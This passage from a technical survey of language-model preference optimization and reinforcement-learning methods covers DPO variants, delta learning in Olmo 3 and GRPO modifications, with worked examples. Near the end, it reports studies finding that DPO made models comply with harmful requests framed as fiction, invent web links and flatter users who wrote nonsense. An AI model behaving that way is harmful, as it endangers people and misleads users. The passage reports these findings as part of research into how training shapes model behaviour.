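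The usual form of APO, APO-zero, minimises −σ(β × log-ratio of chosen) + σ(β × log-ratio of rejected). The first term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, regardless of what happens to the rejected one. On the rice pair, APO-zero gives a slightly higher loss to the version in which both answers became less likely than to the original, whereas DPO gives both the same loss.

### Which methods developers state

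In a model report, "DPO" may refer to the original loss or a close variant. The table separates plain DPO, DPO with a borrowed component, named variants from outside the developer's organisation, and methods from within it. Entries marked "to confirm" are based on how the release is commonly described, not on the developer's own report.

| Release | Year | Preference method | Kind | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
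| Zephyr-Beta | 2023 | DPO | Plain DPO | Lambert |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | DPO, over six rounds | DPO, exact loss to confirm | Lambert and Timbers |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Length-normalized DPO | Borrowed component | Developer |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | Plain DPO | To confirm |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | DPO on Microsoft's own style of pairs | Plain DPO | To confirm |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Reinforcement learning with Google's BOND, WARM and WARP | In-house | To confirm |
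| Command A | 2025 | Cohere's SRPO and CoPG | In-house | To confirm |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | DPO after online reinforcement learning | Plain DPO | To confirm |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Reinforcement learning, no DPO stage | None | To confirm |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | APO | Named variant | Lambert gives DPO; APO to confirm |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 2025 | SimPER | Named variant | Developer |
| Apertus | 2025 | QRPO | In-house | Developer |
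| LFM2 | 2025 | Length-normalized DPO | Borrowed component | Lambert |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | DPO | DPO, exact loss to confirm | Lambert |
| Nemotron 3 | 2025 | DPO plus a good-or-bad classifier loss | Named variant | Lambert |
| K-EXAONE | 2026 | Preference learning | Algorithm to confirm | To confirm |
| Rufus-Air | 2026 | RLHF with an open reward model | Reinforcement learning | Developer |

The table covers well-known releases, some of which are well known because they used something unusual, so it can't show what share of all models use each method. The results also depend heavily on the coding rules. For example, SmolLM3 can accurately be counted as a DPO model if variants are included, or as an APO model if they aren't.

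EXAONE 4.0 is the best-documented case of a developer adopting a named variant developed elsewhere. LG AI Research fine-tuned the model, ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and found that the model had become worse at other kinds of task. It then used SimPER to recover the lost performance. SimPER's loss is the rejected answer's geometric mean probability per token minus the chosen answer's (e^−0.775 = 0.46 and e^−0.5 = 0.61 for the rice pair). It has no β, no γ and no reference model, so a developer has very little to tune.

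LG ran preference optimization in two stages, with the model writing four to 16 answers for each prompt. In the first stage, LG chose the shortest correct answer, which taught the model to reason more briefly. In the second, it chose answers by a preference score and by whether the model had stayed in one language, and it mixed in some first-stage data to keep training stable. LG used its own algorithm, AGAPO, for the earlier reinforcement learning stage, so the release counts as academic uptake for preference optimization and in-house work for reinforcement learning.

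The model card *Apertus 70B 2509* lists "alignment via QRPO". QRPO converts the reward for each answer into a rank among answers that the reference model would have written to the same prompt. It is a university method, but it came from EPFL, the Swiss university that also co-led Apertus. Its inventors' own institution therefore put it into a released model, just as DeepSeek put GRPO into R1. The recipe for the later Apertus v1.1 models kept the original SFT data but used a simplified DPO setup for alignment. That doesn't prove QRPO failed, since a simpler method may just have suited a smaller project.

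A variant can influence a release without appearing in it. Ai2 tried SimPO for Tülu 3 and dropped it, but took the model's length-normalized loss from the SimPO paper, which had reported settings that made this older idea work. Anyone checking the release only for SimPO would record "tried and dropped" and miss this influence. Llama 3 raises a similar classification question because Meta added a term to DPO that keeps the chosen answer likely. Under a strict rule, this counts as DPO with a borrowed component.

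Lambert lists the Nemotron 3 family but doesn't say which model was trained with the combined loss. This entry isn't enough to attribute the loss to Ultra, whose report doesn't mention DPO.

### Whether variants stayed rare because they add little

The list of variants may be short because they don't improve much on DPO, though their inventors' own results suggest otherwise. In *SimPER* (2025), the new method beats DPO on nine of ten benchmarks with a Mistral 7B base model. It leads by 11 points on grade-school mathematics, but most of its other leads are under two points. In papers like this, the inventors run the baselines themselves, and the models and data differ from paper to paper.

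*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares the methods in one code base, changing only the loss. The main comparison trains Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tests them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The training pairs come from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at two of the sizes.

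| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning (a form of GRPO) | 58.0 | Not run |

SimPO moves from last place to first when model size increases to 7 billion parameters. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so both the size and the training method changed. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, which suggests that size caused the change in ranking, but nobody ran full training at 7B to test this directly.

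The reversal may have more to do with formatting than with reasoning. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a more lenient score that looks for the right number anywhere, SimPO drops 4.9 points at 7B and SFT gains 3.9, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The difference might still matter to someone choosing a loss for a model that has to produce machine-readable answers, but it isn't good evidence that SimPO teaches large models to reason better.

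In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The result fits the explanation, but some of the nonsignificant differences were large. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, and a variant called DPOP scored 3.9 above it.

These variants failed because the test was strict. With 19 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so Li divided the usual 5 percent threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction) and required p below 0.0026. ORPO's p-value was 0.013. Given how much scores varied between seeds, a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Li estimates that the experiment could detect a one-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point lead failing the test.

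The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a looser correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With that limit at 5 percent, only SimPO still passes, based on Li's p-values. At 10 percent, ORPO and DPOP also pass as better than DPO, and AlphaPO passes as worse. The experiment therefore rules out large gains from most variants, but not gains of three or four points, which many developers would want.

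In Li's runs, a bug kept the random seed from reaching the code that orders the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. The reported accuracy still varies between seeds for every method, which Li doesn't explain. Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and their ranking held. Li did not repeat this check for the other 16 variants.

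SimPO's settings look wrong as well. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the chosen answer's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to meet SimPO's margin. Ai2, following the SimPO paper, used settings that require a gap of 0.3 or 0.5. The gap on the rice pair is 0.275. A β that small also weakens every update, and at 1.5 billion parameters SimPO improved on the untrained model, but by less than the other methods did. The settings can't fully explain the 11.5-point deficit, because they also produced the best score at 7B. But they make the deficit poor evidence about SimPO used as intended.

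The biggest limit is that all the training was on grade-school mathematics, in one model family. When Li tested the same 1.5B models on MATH, which has harder competition problems, five methods finished within 0.54 points of each other. On general benchmarks, the trained models were within 0.47 points. These small gaps could mean that the loss barely matters, or that a short run on easy arithmetic doesn't carry over to other subjects. Under either interpretation, the results are little evidence of whether a loss makes a model more honest or better at declining harmful requests.

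*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Each algorithm got the same computing budget and a search over three settings, with values chosen after talking to the methods' inventors. The table gives the percentage of answers from each trained model that a larger Gemma model judged better than the SFT model's.

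| Method | Summarising Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

In this comparison, the choice of algorithm matters a lot. IPO ties with DPO on summaries but falls 18 points behind on dialogue. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so chance could move it by about seven points either way, but the 18-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling. The judge agreed with the correct label only 70 percent of the time. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the variants, because this version of DPO collected new preferences during training, while the DPO in most released recipes learns from a fixed dataset.

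The two studies reach different conclusions about how much the loss matters, but neither found a variant that reliably beats DPO, and both found some that do worse. A developer who switches from DPO therefore risks a worse model for an uncertain gain.

Ai2's own tests, run as it prepared to release a model, point the same way. They started from an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 across the benchmarks. Plain DPO scored 55.2, the better of two SimPO runs scored 52.9, and the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5. Length-normalized DPO reached 57.3, but Ai2 also tuned it the most, trying six sets of settings, compared with one for plain DPO. Its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, a spread more than twice the largest gap between any two methods' best runs. This suggests that a team with limited time would learn more from tuning the loss it already has than from trying another.

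Changing the data gave a gain of similar size with less risk. Ai2 replaced the public UltraFeedback dataset with its own mix of answer pairs, which improved the 8B model by 1.8 points and the 70B model by 3.3. New prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. With 64,000 prompts, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as one pair per prompt.

The lack of a reliable gain is therefore part of the explanation. Variants can differ by several points in a given experiment, but their ranking changes with the model, task and settings, so a developer can't know in advance which result will carry over. Timing probably contributed too, since most of the variants appeared in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to reinforcement learning in January 2025, before many teams had reason to revisit their preference loss. Several companies with the staff to test variants, such as Google and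 Cohere, also had their own methods.

### DPO after the move to reinforcement learning

DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. If neither answer to the rice question shows the working clearly, DPO can teach the model to prefer the less confusing one, but it has no example of a clear one. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and the reward model can reinforce a clear one when it appears. Raheja and Pochhi describe a formal version of this argument. Offline methods such as DPO need data that covers whatever any model might write to guarantee the best model, whereas online methods need to cover only what the best model would write.

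That gives well-funded developers a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineers to use methods that can do better. His own projects, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both used DPO, so he is not criticizing a competitor's method.

DPO tends to be one short stage among several in recent recipes that still use it. Liquid AI used it before reinforcement learning in LFM2, as Ai2 had in Tülu 3. In Olmo 3, Ai2 trained on pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Meta and LG put their preference stage after reinforcement learning, where it can restore a conversational manner or shorten the model's reasoning. Lambert suspects that DPO helps most when a model has learned from many different teacher models and its behaviour is uneven, and may help less in a cleaner recipe.

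Preference training is still in use in 2026. A summary of LG's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* lists a preference-learning stage, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning, for a model with 236 billion parameters. NVIDIA used RLHF for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model whose last training stage is RLHF. In that stage, an open reward model scores each answer, and a penalty lowers the score of an answer that is too long, unless the score is already negative.

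Counts based on the largest models will miss some of DPO's remaining use, because the documented cases include small models such as SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and LFM2, which Liquid AI builds for phones and laptops. Small models also account for most downloads.

### Whose preferences the models learned

Developers disclose their loss function more readily than their preference data. Tülu 3 is the best-documented exception. For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The final datasets, which Ai2 published, contain 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. Some secondary accounts give a figure of one million, which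 is far too high.

No person compared the answers in that pipeline. Most DPO training now uses preferences from a strong model, according to Lambert. The phrase "human preferences" in a report's introduction may therefore describe the theory of the method rather than the data.

A recipe can include a human preference dataset without using its human judgements. *Rufus-Air* lists HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used only its prompts for RLHF. Every reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. The developers had also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, but the reward model had difficulty scoring the answers reliably, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following.

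Apertus also used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, but only for ordinary topics. For contested topics, a language model scored answers against the Swiss AI Charter. Two unrelated projects therefore took many of their preferences from one company's reward model, and finding out whose judgements shaped either release requires looking into how Skywork trained it. LG lists a "preference reward" among the scores it used to pick answers for EXAONE 4.0, but doesn't specify in its description of that stage which model produced the reward or what that model was trained on.

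Where people did make the comparisons, as for Llama 3, the data usually stays private. A full disclosure would include the number of annotators, how the developer recruited them, their instructions and how often they disagreed. The answer pairs alone can hide groups with opposing preferences. If half the annotators strongly prefer the one-line rice answer and half strongly prefer the history, the pairs split evenly, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that, when nobody records who made each choice, comparisons of two answers can't reveal such groups and rankings of three or more are necessary. Liu and colleagues warn that methods which assume everyone has the same preferences tend to favour the majority's.

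Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal whose preferences a model learned. When Ai2 relabelled the same 10,000 prompts with five different judge models and trained on each set, the average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

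## From paper to release: the delta learning method in Olmo 3

Developers rarely publish what happened between reading a paper and using its method. Delta learning, a way of building answer pairs for DPO, is an exception. Ai2 used it in Olmo 3 and released the model's data, code and checkpoints, and two members of the project later described what had gone wrong.

### The hypothesis and its first tests

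In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that the gap in quality between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than how good the better one is. If the better answer is no better than what a model already writes, SFT on it should harm the model or at best do nothing. They hypothesized that preference training on the same pair can still improve the model, and take it past the level of the better answer.

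The best-known test in the delta learning paper starts from Tülu 3 8B after SFT but before DPO. It uses answers from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, which score 75.7 and 44.4 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Further training of Tülu 3 8B | GSM8K score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3 |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4 |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's | 81.5 |

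The first and last scores come from the paper's main results, and the two SFT scores come from *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026). The 3B model is only 0.3 points below Tülu on this test, so "weaker" is a slight exaggeration. A pair of smaller Qwen 2.5 models is better evidence. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, averages 11.4 points below Tülu across 11 benchmarks, but DPO on their responses still raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points.

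A toy experiment shows how DPO responds to such a gap. Llama 3.2 3B normally puts about six bold headings in an answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with nearly every word a heading. The pairs trained the model to add headings but didn't indicate how many were enough. This effect is useful when the preferred answers are more correct, but DPO will amplify an unwanted difference just as readily.

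Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. They measure each classifier's skill by α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the perfect ones. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, which helps when

(α_strong − α_weak) × (1 − α_student²) − α_student × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's errors. Suppose a student with α = 0.6 labels about 70 percent of cases correctly, and its teachers, with α = 0.5 and 0.2, label about 67 and 56 percent correctly. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192, so training helps as long as the overlap is below 0.32. With many dimensions and unrelated errors, the overlap is close to zero. Language models learn from similar text and may share errors, so the proof makes the effect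 plausible for them but doesn't guarantee it.

### Replacing 22 models and a judge with two small models

Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data, keeping its prompts and the same starting model.

| | Tülu 3 recipe | Delta learning recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of answers | 22 models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B |
| How to pick the better answer | GPT-4o rates them | Take the larger model's |
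| Cost of judging | About $10,000 | None |
| GPT-4o's rating of the chosen answers, out of 5 | 4.44 | 3.98 |
| Average on 11 benchmarks (57.2 before DPO) | 63.0 | 63.4 |

A lead of 0.4 points is best treated as a tie, but the delta learning recipe used only about 6 percent as much computation to generate its answers as the other recipe. The size rule matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5 percent of pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel the same answers, the average score was 62.9, so adding a judge did not improve the result here.

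The choice of pair matters. The team tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made Tülu worse. Both answers in those pairs were probably much better than Tülu's own. DPO made both less likely, which its loss allows as long as the margin between them grows.

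### What Ai2 used in Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, four months after the paper. The models come in two sizes, 7B and 32B, and two main versions. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly.

One practical reason Ai2 tried delta learning for Think was that the Tülu 3 recipe needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning. Ai2 therefore used just two models on 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 after SFT. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the answer pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

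Although this result resembles the Tülu one, Olmo 3 doesn't test the paper's most surprising claim, that a model can learn from answers no better than its own. Ai2 adopted the pairing and the size rule, but took the better answers from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the model in training. The gains were uneven. AIME 2025 rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

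The DPO stage still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. The 7B model averaged 74.1 with both stages and 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone, based on one run of each.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 first updated its older recipe with newer models and GPT-4.1 as the judge. This gave no gain over the preference data from its previous model, OLMo 2. The team suspected that the answers were now all good, which left little difference between them to learn from. It therefore made sure that weak models always contributed answers, and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

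| Preference data for a development 7B Instruct model | Average on nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 |
| New judged pairs, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The rise from 55.4 to 57.4 is good evidence for the hypothesis, because Ai2 got it by making the rejected answers worse. The gain from combining the two sources is less certain. About two thirds of the 2.8-point improvement over delta pairs alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without it, the combination leads by about one point. Still, the two sources seem to have different strengths. Delta pairs did much better on mathematics, and judged pairs preserved instruction following.

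Ai2 also added 10,000 multi-turn prompts, with pairs that differ only in the last reply. The final Instruct dataset has about 260,000 prompts. Recording this release only as "DPO" would leave out nearly everything that Ai2 changed.

### Problems the paper had not covered

Geng and Lambert describe several obstacles that came up between the paper and the release.

Models trained on other models' answers generated text identifying themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Ai2 removed such text from the chosen answers but not from the rejected ones, because a bad rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast.

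Length bias was harder to spot. Development models did better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to make more things up in conversation. The team traced this to a preference for long answers. In a fifth of the delta pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. That lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but staff preferred the shorter answers, and the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a concise model made better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit.

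Ai2 chose the mix of prompts through a lot of trial and error. Adding code prompts, for example, lowered code scores. The team built nine mixes by hand and kept the one that tested best. Ai2 also tuned the size of the dataset, because scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on one mathematics benchmark kept rising.

Another difficulty came from the order of the stages. One SFT checkpoint scored worse than another on its own but much better after DPO. A team that keeps only the highest-scoring checkpoint at each stage would discard the better starting point for DPO. Researchers studying preference training usually hold the SFT model fixed, but in a model project other people are changing it at the same time.

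Some failures appeared only in large runs. To fix a problem with the training loss, the team had to change settings for communication between GPUs, how its software split the model across them, and details of how the model computed its outputs. These changes had little to do with delta learning, but they were necessary before the method could reach a release.

### What else the pairs taught

Length is one example of a more general weakness in pairs from two fixed models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, anyone can pick the chosen answer from that feature alone with accuracy

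1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of answers and the smaller in 30 percent, bullet points identify the chosen answer 75 percent of the time. More data from the same pair doesn't weaken this cue, but a varied pool of models can, because a model that uses bullet points often will sometimes write the rejected answer.

The team rebuilt an OLMo 2 preference dataset several times, each time using answers from a single pair of models. The original data improved the 1B OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points on average, while the single-pair versions lowered its score by 0.1 points. Length bias can't fully explain the gap, because data from pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost none and still gave poor results. Drawing answers from nine models, without a judge, helped three of the four models tested but didn't match the original data.

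These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of OLMo 2's preference data on the 7B model with a single model pair, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B (55.0 against 54.8). Curci and colleagues didn't test that pair, and most of the models they trained were already finished chat models. The disagreement is unresolved, but it makes a single pair look riskier than the original paper suggested. It also fits Ai2's finding that judged pairs gave Instruct some further benefit.

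Preference pairs can teach unwanted behaviour as well as style. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. Goodfire runs the pairs through a model whose internal concepts it has already labelled, then uses those concepts to predict what DPO will strengthen or suppress. The predictions closely tracked what models learned (R² = 0.9).

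DPO on this data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. A model trained on the original data tried to help with a "thriller" scene about illegally converting a pistol to fully automatic fire, while one trained on corrected data refused. Goodfire also found that DPO taught models to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter users who wrote nonsense about physics. Its fixes only partly removed these two behaviors.

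Goodfire sells the tool it used, and it ran most of these tests on Llama models. But Ai2 describes the same loss of refusals in Olmo, and says the published answer pairs and checkpoints made the tracing possible.

The size rule could produce such pairs whenever the larger model complies and the smaller one refuses. It can't be the only cause, because Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a similar failure in OLMo 2, whose preference data came from a judge. The 7B model refused harmful requests with formatting instructions after SFT but complied with them after DPO.

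Ai2's overall safety scores give little indication of this. The 7B Instruct model's average rose from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO, although the 32B model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranks the 7B model's values at each stage and finds that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

### Use by other developers

Geng and Lambert say that SmolLM3 "converged" on a similar setup, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) supports this. The developers paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, the same models Ai2 later chose, but only for SmolLM3's reasoning mode. For ordinary answers, they used the Tülu 3 preference data. They trained on both datasets with APO, which resolves SmolLM3's entry in the earlier table of releases.

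It is less clear whether Hugging Face arrived at the idea independently, though the timing makes that plausible. It published its account on July 8, 2025, the same month as the delta learning paper, and doesn't mention delta learning or explain the choice of models. Ai2's choice of the same pair is weaker evidence of convergence, because Ettinger and colleagues cite SmolLM3 when they describe how they built theirs.

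AMD's Instella-MoE is a clearer case of later uptake, as its developers reused the Think preference data that Ai2 had released. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, though the same recipe did not lower accuracy in a model without experts. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had set up for much higher learning rates, and DPO improved the model's answers.

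Olmo 3 is weak evidence that academic ideas spread on their merits. Four of the delta learning paper's seven authors also co-authored the Olmo 3 report, and two of them, Geng and Ivison, were core contributors. The people who had to get the method working already understood it and wanted it to succeed. The case shows that a research idea can get into a released model within months and what kind of work that takes, but not how often this happens or whether Ai2 would have persisted through the same problems for a method from outside researchers.

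## Reinforcement learning methods in training frameworks and large models

The Olmo 3 case follows one method into one release. To find out how often published reinforcement learning methods get that far, Pan traced many of them into seven training frameworks, then checked which of the most widely included methods the developers of large models say they used. Most of these methods are small changes to GRPO, so the counts are easier to understand after an explanation of what GRPO computes.

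The changes affect a part of training that uses a lot of computing. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 to 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. The distillation recipes of 2026 still depend on reinforcement learning because developers use it to train the specialist teachers.

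### The GRPO objective

For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers. Training then maximises

(1/G) × Σ over answers [ (1/length) × Σ over tokens min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) ] − β × KL

- r is the token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer.
- A is the answer's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
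- clip holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2.
- β × KL is the same penalty as in RLHF.

Suppose the model answers the rice question four times and only the first answer is right.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 grams | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 700 grams | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 700 grams | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 grams | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

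The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Software that divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation gets advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if the second answer correctly says "75 grams each" before its mistake, training makes that correct step less likely too.

Developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so r starts at 1 and then drifts, and the clip limits how far. If a token in the right answer had a probability of 0.5, the updates can raise that probability to about 0.6, where r reaches 1.2 and the token stops contributing to the update. PPO clips in the same way but estimates the advantage with a second network, often as large as the model. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average.

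### Five changes and the failures behind them

Clip-higher raises the upper limit on r and leaves the lower limit unchanged. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced it in *DAPO* (2025) to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's answers to the same prompt become nearly identical early in training. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit doesn't constrain a token that already has a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch. *DAPO* sets the upper ε to 0.28, which lets the rarer token rise to 0.0128. After ten batches at the limit, that token would reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

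The same paper contains three more changes that Pan counts as separate methods. Dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in them is zero. Token-level loss aggregation divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally. The third change either ignores answers that hit the length limit or gradually lowers the reward as answers approach it. Together with clip-higher, these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30 to 50 on AIME 2024. Clip-higher added two points and dynamic sampling eight, but the team added the techniques one after another, so each gain depends on what was already in place.

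Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from the GRPO objective, one by the answer's length and one by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length makes wrong answers longer, because it weakens the penalty on each token of a long answer. Given the same negative advantage, a token in a 500-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 50-token one. This bias may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer throughout training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO shortens wrong answers and leaves accuracy about the same.

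Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of 16 answers with one right, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies the update by about four, compared with two in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes easy and hard prompts as having larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer answers to those prompts. The average absolute advantage across all 16 answers is about 0.48 in the group with one right answer and 1 in the evenly split group.

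GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole answers instead of tokens. In a 2,000-token answer where one token has a ratio of 1.5 and all the others 1, GRPO would clip that token, while GSPO's ratio is only 1.0002. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 in their experiments in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, so GSPO would not clip the answer.

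Their reason was instability in mixture-of-experts models, which route tokens to experts. In one Qwen model, about 10 percent of the experts active for a given answer changed after a single update. A token's probability could therefore change sharply even when the probability of the whole answer had barely changed. The team had previously kept GRPO stable by forcing the model to reuse its old experts, and GSPO made that unnecessary.

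GSPO may work mostly because it clips whole answers, rather than for the reason its inventors give. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight on the update, keeping the clipping in both. The learning curves mostly overlap, though the comparison covers only one model and one mathematics dataset.

CISPO came from a problem MiniMax had with clipping while training M1. Words such as "However" and "Wait" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but they start out rare. One update could push their ratio past the limit, and GRPO then ignored them for the rest of the batch. MiniMax found the problem especially severe with M1's hybrid architecture. It also found DAPO's higher upper limit less effective in its own setup, which made 16 rounds of updates per batch. CISPO caps the ratio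 but keeps the token, whose contribution becomes

capped r × A × log(probability of the token)

where training treats the capped ratio as a fixed number. Suppose "Wait" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 in a right answer, so r is 2. Under GRPO it no longer contributes. Under CISPO with a cap of, say, 1.5, it still contributes with a weight of 1.5. MiniMax reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half the training steps.

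Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects for a mismatch between the two programs that training frameworks use, a fast one to generate answers and another to train the model. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in a blog post that the two programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights. In extreme cases, one gives a probability of 1 and the other 0. TIS multiplies each token's update by min(w, τ), where w is the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, and τ is a cap.

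Masked importance sampling addresses the same mismatch by dropping tokens whose w falls outside set limits. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on Inclusion AI's Ring-1T model, uses limits of 0.5 and 5. Three tokens with w of 0.2, 3 and 8 would then get weights of 0, 3 and 0, whereas TIS with a cap of 2 would give them 0.2, 2 and 2.

How much this correction helps depends on the run. In a later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the largest gaps grow with answer length, that the mismatch may not matter on simple tasks, and that TIS did not always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An alternative is higher numerical precision. MiniMax computed M1's output layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99 and let the reward start rising. Yao and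 colleagues tried the same fix in their setup, where it narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Most of this evidence comes from the inventors' own comparisons, and much of it from competition mathematics. It is good evidence that the failures are real, but weaker evidence that each fix is the best available, since several fixes address the same failure.

### How many methods reach a framework

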